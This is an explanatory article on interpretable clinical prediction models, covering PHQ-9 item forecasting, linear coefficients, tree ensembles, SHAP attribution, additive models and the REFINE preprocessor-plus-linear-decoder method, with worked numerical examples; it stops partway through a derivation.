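# Interpretable clinical prediction models with a nonlinear preprocessor and a linear decoder

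## Clinical prediction models and what makes one inspectable

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates a patient's present condition or future outcome from recorded data. Some are simple enough to work out on paper. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a seven-item score that the study protocol *Developing and validating a clinical prediction model* (2025) cites as an example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The doctor adds up points for age, diabetes, an earlier stroke and a few other factors, and uses the total to help decide whether the patient should take a blood thinner. Other models combine hundreds of measurements in ways that nobody could follow by hand.

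A forecasting model may use only information the clinic has when it makes the forecast (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, *Developing clinical prediction models*, 2024). This information comes from a first assessment, called the baseline, and the model tries to forecast the results of a later one, called the follow-up. Researchers fit the model to patients with data from both assessments. They should then test it on other patients, because a model with many adjustable parameters can overfit, matching quirks of its training data but failing on new patients. Reviews that Efthimiou and colleagues cite counted 606 prediction models for covid-19 and 308 in psychiatry, most of the psychiatric ones at high risk of bias.

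### A total score and the items under it

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression: loss of interest, low mood, bad sleep, fatigue, changed appetite, feelings of worthlessness, poor concentration, restlessness or slowing, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each question, or item, is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The trial protocol *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder* sets out the usual severity bands, in which a total of 10 to 14 counts as moderate depression.

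Two people can both score 12 with very different symptoms. One has the maximum on sleep, fatigue, appetite and concentration and zero on everything else, while the other has the maximum on mood, interest, worthlessness and thoughts of death. The total puts them in the same band, though few clinicians would treat them alike. Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, argue that adding up symptoms assumes they are interchangeable, and that the evidence is against this. In one study they review, of 3,703 depressed outpatients, sad mood accounted for 20.9% of the explained variance in impaired functioning and oversleeping for 0.9%. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* reports 1,030 distinct symptom profiles among these patients, an average of 3.6 patients per profile.

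Fried and Nesse's review describes a study of medical residents under stress. Women seemed to be at greater risk of depression based on the total score. On individual symptoms, women were more prone to worsening sleep, appetite, concentration and fatigue, while men were more likely to develop suicidal thoughts. A model that forecast only the total score would have drawn attention away from the men, despite their higher risk of suicidal thoughts.

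So there is a case for forecasting all nine items. Martin, Pate and colleagues (2025) observe in *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes* that most clinical prediction models forecast a single outcome, even when the decision depends on several. In their example, a doctor considering blood thinners needs to know the risk of a clot and the risk of a bleed, but a stroke score covers only the first.

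Strobl (2026), in *Task-aligned outcome learning in psychiatry*, agrees that a total score can hide a drug's effects when one symptom improves and another gets worse, but warns that analysing every item separately replaces one endpoint with many and reduces statistical power. He prefers a small number of composite scores in that setting. This objection applies most strongly to trials, where each item requires another significance test. In forecasting, the main drawback of using individual items is noise, since one answer on a four-point scale is harder to predict than the sum of nine.

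### Reading a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Suppose a model forecasts three PHQ-9 items from the same three items at baseline. The numbers here are invented:

| Baseline item | Follow-up mood | Follow-up sleep | Follow-up fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sleep | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Fatigue | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

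Each forecast also starts from a constant of 0.2. Ana scores 2 on mood, 3 on sleep and 1 on fatigue, so her forecast for sleep is 0.2 + 0.1×2 + 0.5×3 + 0.2×1 = 2.1. The 0.5 in the middle of the table means that one more point of bad sleep at baseline adds half a point to any patient's sleep forecast, whatever their other two answers, as long as those are held fixed. The coefficient describes only the formula, so it does not mean that treating Ana's sleep now would lower her later score by half a point.

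The same arithmetic gives Ana 1.6 for mood and 1.6 for fatigue, and her three forecasts add up to 5.3. Ben has her mood and sleep scores swapped, 3 and 2. His forecasts are 2.0 for mood, 1.7 for sleep and 1.6 for fatigue, which also add up to 5.3. Adding along each row of the table gives the coefficients of a model for the total, which are 0.8 for mood, 0.8 for sleep and 0.7 for fatigue. The totals match because mood and sleep have the same coefficient in that model. Nobody can work back from these sums to the full table.

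With all nine items, the table has 81 entries. This table is the coefficient matrix, and much of the appeal of linear models in medicine is that it can be printed.

### What trees can capture

A decision tree makes its forecast by applying a sequence of yes-or-no tests. A small tree might forecast a follow-up sleep score of 2 if baseline mood and baseline sleep are both 2 or higher, and a score of 1 otherwise. Under this rule, bad sleep adds one point to the forecast for people with a high mood score and nothing for people with a low one. A linear model on the same inputs uses one coefficient for sleep in both groups. An analyst can add an interaction term by hand if she knows to look for it, but nine items already make 36 pairs, before counting thresholds or three-way combinations.

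Single trees are unstable, so people usually combine many. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of the patients and with a random choice of inputs at each question, and averages their forecasts. Boosting (XGBoost is the best-known program) adds small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the trees before it. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, that such ensembles do very well on tabular patient data without the huge datasets that deep learning needs, but that they can become a black box in a way that one tree is not. A forecast averaged over five hundred trees can't be read as a sentence, the way a single path through one tree can.

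### Measuring accuracy

For a numerical outcome such as a symptom score, the usual measure is the correlation *r* between predicted and actual values. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, trained a linear model on 366 inpatients to estimate current depression severity from five variables, including neuroticism and childhood emotional abuse. Across nine other samples, the correlation averaged 0.60, ranging from 0.48 in a general population sample to 0.73 in hospital patients. They convert *r* into a rate of correct guesses using (50 + 50*r*)%, which gives 80% here. This figure is generous, because if two bell-shaped variables are each split at the median, a correlation of 0.60 puts about 70% of people on the right side.

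For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers mostly report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome receives a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a model predicts risks of 0.8 and 0.4 for two patients who turn out to be depressed, and 0.5 and 0.2 for two who don't. Of the four pairs with one depressed and one non-depressed patient, the model ranks three correctly, so its AUC is 0.75.

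A constant error affects neither correlation nor AUC. Adding two points to every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged, and AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked. Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed levels, therefore needs a separate check.

A readable model is sometimes only slightly less accurate than one that is harder to read. *The occurrence of and risk factors for depressive symptomatology in myocarditis survivors* compared three ways of identifying marked depressive symptoms in survey respondents who had survived myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The random forest reached an AUC of 0.91, XGBoost 0.89 and a penalised regression, which is a linear model with its coefficients shrunk towards zero, 0.86. All three figures are inflated because the inputs included anxiety and emotional wellbeing, which are closely related to depression.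 The tree methods and the regression also relied on different inputs, which the AUCs don't show. Both tree methods ranked the same wellbeing and anxiety measures at the top, while the regression gave more weight to smoking, employment and whether the person was a caregiver.

### Attribution, local and global

An attribution is a statement of how much each input contributed to a prediction. For models too tangled to read, the most widely used method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start from the average prediction over all patients, when nothing is known about this one. Reveal the patient's inputs one at a time and note how far each moves the expected prediction. The order matters, so repeat this for every possible order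 and take the average. For *M* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The contributions always add up to the gap between this patient's prediction and the average. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scheme has this property along with two further ones, chiefly that an input's share never falls when the model changes so as to depend on it more.

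The small tree above can serve as a test. Suppose half of all patients score 2 or more on mood and half score 2 or more on sleep, independently. A quarter of patients then get a forecast of 2 and the rest get 1, so the average forecast is 1.25. Ana is high on both items. If her mood score is considered first, it raises the expected forecast by 0.25, to 1.5, and her sleep score then raises it by 0.5, to 2. If her sleep score is considered first, sleep adds 0.25 and mood adds 0.5. Each item therefore contributes 0.375 on average, and adding both contributions to 1.25 gives Ana's forecast of 2.

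Carla sleeps as badly as Ana but has a mood score of 0, so her forecast is 1. The same procedure gives her mood −0.375 and her sleep +0.125, a third of the credit that Ana's identical sleep score gets. Her sleep gets credit even though the tree doesn't use sleep for patients with her mood score, because the procedure compares her with the average patient. The +0.125 therefore doesn't mean that her forecast would fall if she slept better.

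These attributions are local, meaning they hold for one patient. A global attribution holds for the whole model, and the standard example is the coefficients of a linear model. SHAP also works on linear models, where, if the inputs are independent, each contribution is the coefficient times the patient's distance from the mean. If the average baseline sleep score is 1, Ana's score of 3 contributes 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0. Other patients' contributions differ, but they are all calculated from the same coefficient. A forest has no such coefficient. For the full PHQ-9, it yields a separate set of 81 SHAP values for each patient, covering nine inputs for each of nine forecasts. Analysts often average these values to get a global picture. Strobl (2026), in *Global Interpretability via Automated Preprocessing*, calls such averaging typically heuristic and says that it may obscure real differences between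 patients. Exact SHAP values also require every subset of the inputs, so software approximates them, often by treating the inputs as independent, which questionnaire items are not.

Explanations also differ in whether they are part of the model or produced afterwards. The linear table is the model, so anyone who reads it is reading the calculation itself. SHAP values for a forest come from a second procedure that summarises what the forest did. People have long disagreed about whether medicine should accept such after-the-fact ("post hoc") explanations.

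### Three levels of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three properties that "transparent" can refer to, and so challenges the claim that linear models are transparent and all others are opaque.

- **Simulatability.** Can a person take the inputs and the coefficients and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time?
- **Decomposability.** Does each input, each coefficient and each step have a meaning that someone can put into words?
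- **Algorithmic transparency.** Is the training procedure understood, for instance by a proof that it arrives at a single best solution?

The three-item model meets all three criteria. Enlarging it makes the first harder to meet. A person can still work through eighty-one coefficients with a pocket calculator, but Sheu (2020), writing for psychiatrists in *Illuminating the Black Box*, doubts that a linear regression with thousands of dimensions and many interaction terms should be called interpretable, even though each coefficient keeps its textbook definition. Lipton goes further and suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep enough decision tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by Lipton's three properties, though it takes the third to mean that the path from input to output is open to scrutiny, which differs from understanding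 the training.

Decomposability is the property that matters most for what follows. It requires the inputs themselves to be meaningful. Lipton points out that linear models often match the accuracy of neural networks only when they use heavily engineered features, which are computed from the raw data by elaborate transformations. The model is still linear and its training is still well understood. But while a clinician can dispute a coefficient of 0.5 on "baseline sleep score", they can't do the same for the output of a long chain of computations unless somebody can say what that output represents. Neural networks usually take in raw or lightly processed data, so their inputs can be more meaningful than those of such a linear model.

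Some recent models go into this territory on purpose. Write *x* for the patient's recorded data. A preprocessor *h*, which may be a random forest or anything else, turns *x* into a list of intermediate values *h*(*x*). A linear decoder then multiplies those values by a coefficient matrix β, and the prediction is

*h*(*x*)β.

If *h* returns the data unchanged, this is the ordinary linear model in the table above. Strobl's REFINE, which forecasts every item of a psychiatric questionnaire, instead uses a learned *h* that produces one adjusted value per item. This is meant to provide the flexibility of the forest while keeping the printed table.

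A linear last step alone guarantees very little about whether the whole model can be inspected. If *h* is a forest that already produces the final forecasts and β is the identity matrix, the last step is linear and easy to read, but it only copies the forecasts and does not show how the patient's answers led to them. Useful designs lie somewhere between this case and the plain linear model, but the algebra does not show where.

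## Models that transform the inputs first and add them up last

In a model of the form *h*(*x*)β, the meaning of each term in the final sum depends on which inputs went into it. Some preprocessors compute each intermediate value from one input alone, so the sleep answer produces one value and the mood answer another. Others let every answer affect every value. The final step is the same in both designs, but in the second, much of the size of a term labelled "sleep" may come from the mood answer.

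### One curve per input

The classic single-input design is the generalized additive model (GAM), which replaces each coefficient of a linear model with a curve:

forecast = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Each f is a function of one input, learned from the data. If the model is written as *h*(*x*)β, the intermediate values are the outputs of these functions and every weight is 1.

Suppose a GAM forecasts the PHQ-9 total from hours of sleep and age, with a constant of 8 (the numbers are again invented). The sleep curve adds 3 points at four hours, subtracts 1 at eight hours and adds 1 at ten. The age curve adds 0.5 at age 30 and subtracts 0.5 at age 60. The forecast for a 30-year-old who sleeps four hours is 8 + 3 + 0.5 = 11.5. A linear model could not reproduce the dip at eight hours, because it has only one slope for sleep.

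The constant and the two curves are the whole model, so anyone can work out a patient's forecast by reading a value off each curve and adding both to the constant. Moving from four hours of sleep to eight lowers the forecast by 4 points at every age, because the age term stays the same. Each curve therefore applies to all patients, whereas a SHAP value from a forest applies to only one. The drawback is that there is more to read than in the linear model, since forecasting nine items from nine items takes 81 curves instead of 81 numbers.

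For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and a fixed S-shaped function converts this into a probability. The curves are still exact, but they use a scale few people think in. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises one patient's risk from 10% to 23% and another's from 50% to 73%.

Statisticians traditionally fit the curves with splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, uses boosted trees instead. Each small tree is allowed to test only one input, so all the trees for sleep add up to a single step-shaped curve, and thousands of trees reduce to a few pages of graphs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the EBM's explanations for single patients are exact because they consist of the numbers that the model adds up.

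*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gave each input its own neural network. Each network takes in one number and returns one number, so its behaviour can be plotted on a graph however deep it is. Agarwal and colleagues found that these models were more accurate than simpler models such as logistic regression and shallow trees, but similar in accuracy to the best existing GAMs, although the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that they perform better than GAMs. Their advantage over existing GAMs is mostly convenience, since the networks can be combined with other network components and trained on several outcomes at once. *DeepGAM* adapts the idea to diagnosing depression and selects features during training.

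### Pairs of inputs

No sum of single-input curves can reproduce the small tree from the previous section, which forecasts 2 for patients who score high on both mood and sleep and 1 for everyone else. If the four combinations of high and low are equally common, the best additive fit forecasts 1.75 for patients high on both, 1.25 for those high on one and 0.75 for those high on neither, so every forecast is off by a quarter of a point. The additive fit also adds half a point for bad sleep whatever the mood score, though in the tree sleep affects the forecast only when the mood score is high.

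EBMs can fix this with pairwise terms, each a function f(x₁, x₂) of two inputs. Here the term adds 0.25 when mood and sleep are both high or both low, and subtracts 0.25 otherwise, which reproduces the tree exactly. Each pairwise term can be drawn as a heat map, so people can still inspect the complete model if there are not too many maps.

But pairwise terms make the single-input curves harder to interpret, because an effect can move between a curve and a map. Walters, Ortega Martorell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support*, extract functions of one and two variables from a trained black box. Their method, an anchored decomposition, holds the other inputs at reference values and records how the output changes as one or two inputs vary. In the small tree, if the reference is a patient low on both items, raising mood or sleep alone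 changes nothing, but raising both adds a point. The pairwise term therefore carries the entire effect and the two curves are flat. In the version above, which centres each term on its average, both curves rise by half a point. Both versions give every patient the same forecast, but only the centred version would lead a clinician who looked at just the sleep curve to conclude that sleep matters by itself.

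This is a good reason to leave out pairwise terms where the data allow it. *From population norms to personalized trajectories* (2026), which uses an EBM to estimate a person's expected cognitive score at the first visit, omits them so that readers can understand each feature's effect independently. Walters and colleagues keep pairwise terms but prune them heavily with a penalty that sets weak terms to zero. On MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, their sparse models performed about as well as the black-box models they were derived from, and sometimes better.

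### What the restriction costs

The accuracy a single-input model loses depends on how much the inputs interact. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430 on one set of survey inputs. The best of the other models, a large pretrained network for tables called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The largest difference that would count as negligible, set in advance, was 0.005. The EBM's predictions also correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree ensembles, so the models largely agreed about individual people as well as on average. Scoring the 88,413 test respondents took the EBM a tenth of a second and TabICL about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

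*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that a spline GAM had a lower AUC than the black box (0.900 versus 0.917).

A small gap in this kind of comparison is evidence about the data as well as the model. The EBM could not represent complicated interactions, so if it performs nearly as well as models that can, those interactions added little to the predictions. The same inference fails for mixing designs, as the next few examples show.

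### Encoders that mix

An encoder is a preprocessor built from a neural network. An encoder for medical text or images almost has to combine some inputs, since a single word or pixel means little by itself. Designs differ in how much of the record each encoder is allowed to combine.

K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, confine the mixing to one part of a clinical note. Their model, CALM, predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The notes written on admission have eight sections, such as chief complaint, medical history and physical exam. A language model processes each section separately and a small output layer turns the result into a score ℓ, after which CALM takes the average and adds a constant:

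*z* = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ₈)/8 + *b*

CALM lets any word change the effect of any other word in the same section, but not in other sections, so at the section level it is a GAM. It lacks the GAM's graphs, however, because a section of text has no axis to plot it on. K and colleagues instead print the scores for common phrases, using notes that a language model first rewrote as 50 questions and answers. These scores revealed that "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" got different risk scores even though they mean the same thing. A reader can find such a flaw only by trying the right phrases, whereas an odd bump in a sleep curve is visible at a glance.

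A laboratory value that looks normal by itself may be alarming at a certain age, and plain CALM misses this if the two facts are in different sections. K and colleagues therefore added pairwise terms and tested four settings with each of five language models. The best setting beat plain CALM for four of the models, but all four settings did slightly worse for the fifth, Phi-3.5-mini.

Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, allow mixing across a whole data source. One network takes in 17 vital signs and related measurements, hour by hour, for the patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Another takes in all the clinical notes from the same period. Each outputs a probability of death, which the model converts to log-odds and standardises, giving *z*₁ for vitals and *z*₂ for notes.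 Logistic regression then joins the two branches:

log-odds of death = *b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂

This sum has only two terms, one for the vitals and one for the notes. A doctor can see exactly how far each moved the estimate, which is useful if, say, she knows that the notes are out of date, but she can't see which vital sign was responsible. To find that out, Bakumenko and colleagues use integrated gradients, an after-the-fact method that adds up a network's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank record to the patient's own. The model is thus close to the degenerate case from the previous section, where the linear step only copies a finished forecast.

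*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) goes further by letting each intermediate value depend on an entire chest X-ray. For each disease, a generator network computes a map of the changes that would make the image look free of that disease. During training, a second network is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones without the disease, which pushes the generator towards realistic changes. The map should show large changes around an enlarged heart and hardly any around a normal one. Attri-Net then averages the 320 × 320 pixel map into a 10 × 10 grid, and a logistic regression adds up the 100 values, each multiplied by its own fixed weight.

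The weights and the average maps together give a global picture of the model. When Sun and colleagues added a text label to X-rays showing an enlarged heart, they could see from this picture that the model was using the label as a shortcut. The maps for single patients did less well. On the CheXpert dataset, only 21% of the highlighted evidence fell inside the regions experts had marked as diseased, compared with 22% for SHAP applied to an ordinary black-box network. Training the generator to stay within plausible regions raised the figure to 40% but lowered the AUC from 0.873 to 0.848. The researchers suspect that the unguided model had been gaining accuracy from features unrelated to the disease.

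With AICNN, which Shi and colleagues published in 2025, the encoder can mix everything but must produce values that line up with the original inputs, one for one. A linear predictor then classifies the patient from these values. Strobl, who calls it the closest method to REFINE that he found and uses it as a rival in his experiments, explains that the training objective combines two aims. In outline:

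loss = prediction error + λ × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error measures how far the intermediate values differ from the inputs they are meant to represent, and λ sets the error's weight in the loss. If λ is very large, the encoder returns the inputs almost unchanged and AICNN becomes a plain linear classifier. If λ is zero, the value in the "sleep" position need not reflect sleep, and the encoder could put its entire prediction there. Strobl objects that between these extremes, improving one part of the loss can worsen the other. Concept bottleneck models instead train each intermediate value to match a concept that people have named.

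Three of these designs come with accuracy figures that allow some comparison:

| Model and data | Terms in the final sum | AUC | AUC of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, admission notes | 8 sections | 0.862 | 0.874 (same language model, whole note at once) |
| Two-branch model, vitals and notes | 2 branches | 0.891 | 0.87–0.90 (typical published models) |
| Attri-Net, CheXpert X-rays | 100 squares | 0.873 | 0.875 (ResNet50) |
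| Attri-Net, ChestX-ray8 | 100 squares | 0.779 | 0.778 (ResNet50) |
| Attri-Net, VinDr-CXR | 100 squares | 0.789 | 0.764 (ResNet50) |

The CALM row is the cleanest test because both versions use the same language model (Qwen3-8B) and differ in whether the sections can interact. The gap looks wider on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is better suited to rare outcomes and summarises how many of the patients a model flags actually die. On this measure, CALM scored 0.496 and the unrestricted version scored 0.532, while guessing would score about 0.10. The two versions scored about the same on a set of long discharge notes.

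The other comparisons are less strict. The two-branch model clearly beat its own better branch, which had an AUC of 0.876. But the range listed beside it comes from studies with different patients, and no unrestricted network used the same data. ResNet50 is a standard image network and far from the strongest available. A top entry in the CheXpert competition reached 0.930, and on VinDr-CXR another interpretable network in the same study reached 0.836.

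Attri-Net's generator is a large unrestricted network trained partly on the classification task, so it can shape the map to suit the regression. The linear step at the end therefore barely limits what the model can compute, and Attri-Net performing about as well as a black box is not evidence that the black box was unnecessary.

### Exact sums with unexplained terms

The best argument for mixing encoders comes from cancer research. In *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State–Niche Correlation*, Xiao, He and colleagues (2026) predict how far each gene's activity in a cell departs from what is normal for that cell type, given the cells around it. A large network processes each neighbour together with the receiving cell and the distance between them. For each gene, the model then computes one contribution per neighbour and adds these up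 to get the prediction.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the encoder can be as nonlinear as anyone likes without spoiling the sum. Whatever happened earlier, once the contributions exist the model only adds them, so they account for the whole prediction. Trouble starts when the nonlinear step comes after the addition. Suppose two neighbours send messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ and the model squares their total:

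(*m*₁ + *m*₂)² = *m*₁² + *m*₂² + 2*m*₁*m*₂

The last term involves both neighbours, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. SHAP would split it by a convention, but a model whose final step is addition never needs such a split.

The argument is correct, and it applies equally to Attri-Net's squares and to questionnaire items. The additive output was also nearly as accurate here as a second output, which let the neighbours' signals interact freely before pooling them. The average correlation between predicted and actual gene activity was 0.190 for the additive output and 0.193 for the second.

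The argument does not establish where each contribution came from. In the tumour model, a contribution is a value multiplied by an attention weight, and the weights of all the neighbours must add up to 1. If there are only two neighbours, with equal weights, and the first has a value of 1, it contributes 0.5. If a cell with a weight of 0.75 replaces the second neighbour, the first neighbour's contribution falls to 0.25, even though the first neighbour has not changed. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and describe each contribution as made in the context of the whole neighbourhood.

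The same thing can happen with a questionnaire. A preprocessor might leave the sleep score alone when the mood score is 2 or higher and halve it otherwise, and the decoder might then give the result a weight of 0.5. Ana scores 2 on mood and 3 on sleep, so her sleep term is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Carla has the same sleep score but a mood score of 0, so her sleep term is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Both terms are exact, but if Ana's mood improved and her mood score fell below 2, her sleep term would halve even if she slept as badly as before. Her doctor couldn't tell this from the printed weights. The weight of 0.5 is the effect of the adjusted sleep value, while the effect of the sleep answer itself is 0.5 for Ana and 0.25 for Carla.

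*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) warns that, in general, intermediate values learned without explicit constraints may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions among the inputs, which makes the explanations unstable. The obvious remedy is to limit how much the preprocessor mixes the inputs without forbidding mixing entirely.

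Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *LiD-GLM*, do this with a number that the user sets. Their preprocessor returns each input plus a learned correction ν, which may depend on all the inputs:

forecast = β₀ + β₁(x₁ + ν₁(*x*)) + … + β_p(x_p + ν_p(*x*))

A bound *L* limits any change in the corrections to *L* times the distance the inputs move. With *L* = 0 the model is linear, and a larger *L* lets it depart further from the printed weights.

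A reader can use a bound like this to work out how far to trust a weight. The linear table in the previous section forecasts sleep with weights of 0.1 for mood, 0.5 for sleep and 0.2 for fatigue. If *L* = 0.3, one more point of bad sleep moves the corrections by at most 0.3 in total, measured as straight-line distance. The change in the forecast can then differ from the printed effect by at most 0.3 × √(0.1² + 0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.16. So the true effect of a point of sleep lies between 0.34 and 0.66 for every patient. For mood the range runs from −0.06 to 0.26, so the printed 0.1 doesn't establish whether the effect is positive or negative. Splittgerber and colleagues accept that a model able to learn complex interactions can't guarantee the direction of an effect.

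They also deal with an ambiguity that affects mixing designs generally, which is that the printed weights can change without changing the model's behaviour. If every correction is minus half of its input, for example, the adjusted values are half the original inputs, and doubling all the weights restores the same forecasts. After training, LiD-GLM therefore moves any part of the corrections that is a linear function of the inputs back into the weights. Earlier models that put an unrestricted network in front of a linear one don't have this safeguard, and Splittgerber and colleagues note that there is no guarantee of how well those models' weights describe their behaviour.

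REFINE also mixes its inputs, since its forest computes each adjusted value from all the baseline items, along with facts such as age and sex. It doesn't limit how far an adjusted value can move from the patient's answer, and relies instead on the choice of prediction target for the forest.

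## How REFINE builds its preprocessor and its linear decoder

Strobl chose the forest's target to give questionnaires a data-cleaning step like those used in other sciences. Researchers who study brain scans or gene activity usually remove artefacts from the raw measurements, often with highly nonlinear steps, before fitting a linear model. The model's coefficients still refer to particular brain locations or genes.

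### What a preprocessor should keep

In RNA sequencing, a machine reads short fragments of RNA, and software counts how many come from each gene. *A survey of best practices for RNA-seq data analysis* (Conesa, Madrigal and colleagues, 2016) explains that raw counts are not enough to compare samples, because they also depend on the length of the RNA molecule and the total number of reads. One common correction divides the count by the length in thousands of bases and by the total reads in millions. A gene 2,000 bases long with 400 reads in a sample of 20 million gets 400/(2 × 20) = 10. If the laboratory sequences the same tissue twice as deeply and finds 800 reads out of 40 million, the result is still 10, so the correction has removed the effect of sequencing depth while leaving a value that describes the same gene.

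In brain imaging, software removes the skull and surrounding fluid from the image, suppresses artefacts and often smooths the image by averaging each voxel (a small cube of brain) with its neighbours. Strobl points out that linear models trained on smoothed images often have coefficients that form coherent regions, which are easier to match to what is known about the brain. However, according to *Decoding social intentions in human prehensile actions*, smoothing improves the signal in conventional analyses but is a bad idea before decoding a person's intentions from patterns of voxels, because it might cancel out differences between neighbouring areas with different functions.

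Questionnaire answers have no spatial neighbours to average over and no known quantity, such as gene length, to correct for. Strobl therefore starts from two requirements for any preprocessor whose output people are meant to interpret.

One goal is for the preprocessor to keep what is reproducible over time. The processed baseline values should help predict later assessments, and later assessments should contain enough of the same signal to reconstruct the processed baseline values. Strobl asks for both because he thinks a preprocessor could succeed at only one by exploiting chance features of a particular visit, such as a change of interviewer or a relative in the room.

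This requirement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If a patient's mother sits in on every interview and he plays down his suspiciousness each time, the low score is reproducible and the preprocessor should keep it. But the preprocessor may discard a real bout of insomnia that ends before the follow-up, along with careless answers.

The other requirement is that each item keep its meaning. A preprocessor may use the mood answer to correct a noisy sleep answer, but the result must still represent sleep, just as a smoothed voxel still represents the same place in the brain. Otherwise a coefficient labelled "sleep" would be unrelated to the question the patient answered.

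### Fitting the model for one follow-up

REFINE fits a separate model for each follow-up time *t*. Write X₀ for the baseline items, Xₜ for the same items at follow-up and Z for other baseline facts, which in Strobl's psychiatric examples are age and sex. All scores count from their average, so 0 means average and 1 means one point above it. The procedure is:

1. Regress the baseline items on the follow-up items by ordinary least squares. This gives a square matrix B, chosen so that XₜB is as close as possible to X₀.
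2. Compute XₜB for every training patient. This is the follow-up-based proxy, a version of the baseline answers that contains only what the follow-up answers can reproduce linearly.
3. Invert B to get the decoder, β = B⁻¹.
4. Train a random forest to predict the proxy from X₀ and Z. Its outputs, *h*(X₀, Z), are the stabilised items.
5. For a new patient, run the forest on the baseline data and multiply its output by β.

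The regression in the first step runs backwards in time, which is possible because the training patients have already had both assessments.

Suppose the questionnaire has two items, mood and sleep, and the backward regression gives this B:

| | Baseline mood | Baseline sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up mood | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Follow-up sleep | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Eva, a training patient, scored 2 on mood and 1 on sleep at follow-up. Her proxy for mood is 0.6×2 + 0.1×1 = 1.3, and her proxy for sleep is 0.2×2 + 0.5×1 = 0.9. If her actual baseline answers were 1.8 for mood and 0.2 for sleep, her data train the forest to give patients of her age and sex with those answers stabilised values near 1.3 and 0.9.

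Dan is a new patient. Suppose that people with his baseline answers, age and sex score 1.0 on mood and −0.5 on sleep at follow-up, on average. Their average proxy is then 0.6×1.0 + 0.1×(−0.5) = 0.55 for mood and 0.2×1.0 + 0.5×(−0.5) = −0.05 for sleep. A perfectly trained forest would output these two numbers for Dan. The decoder is the inverse of B:

| | Follow-up mood | Follow-up sleep |
|---|---|---|
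| Stabilised mood | 1.79 | −0.71 |
| Stabilised sleep | −0.36 | 2.14 |

Multiplying gives 1.79×0.55 − 0.36×(−0.05) = 1.0 for mood and −0.71×0.55 + 2.14×(−0.05) = −0.5 for sleep, which are the expected follow-up scores. The decoder needs weights above 1 here because the proxy is a shrunken version of the follow-up scores.

Strobl calls the follow-up scores privileged information, meaning data available in training but not when the model is in use. Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021), in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, studied a case where such data help. Their models predict an outcome from baseline, but training also uses measurements taken in between, such as laboratory values from intermediate visits. One linear model predicts the second visit from the first, another predicts the third from the second, and so on up to the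 outcome. Karlsson and colleagues proved that when every step is linear with well-behaved random noise, this chain is on average at least as accurate as a direct regression on the same number of patients.

Their result doesn't carry over to REFINE, whose privileged data are the outcomes themselves. Any supervised model sees the outcomes in training, so REFINE has no extra information to learn from. Even true intermediate data can make predictions worse. In one of Karlsson and colleagues' examples, the middle measurement is the square of the baseline value, and the outcome is the square root of that measurement, plus noise. The outcome is then a straight-line function of the baseline, which a direct regression can fit but a chain of linear steps can't.

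### Why the product is the expected follow-up

Dan's numbers came out exactly because of a short piece of algebra:

*h*(X₀, Z)β = E(XₜB | X₀, Z)B⁻¹ = E(Xₜ | X₀, Z)BB⁻¹ = E(Xₜ | X₀, Z)

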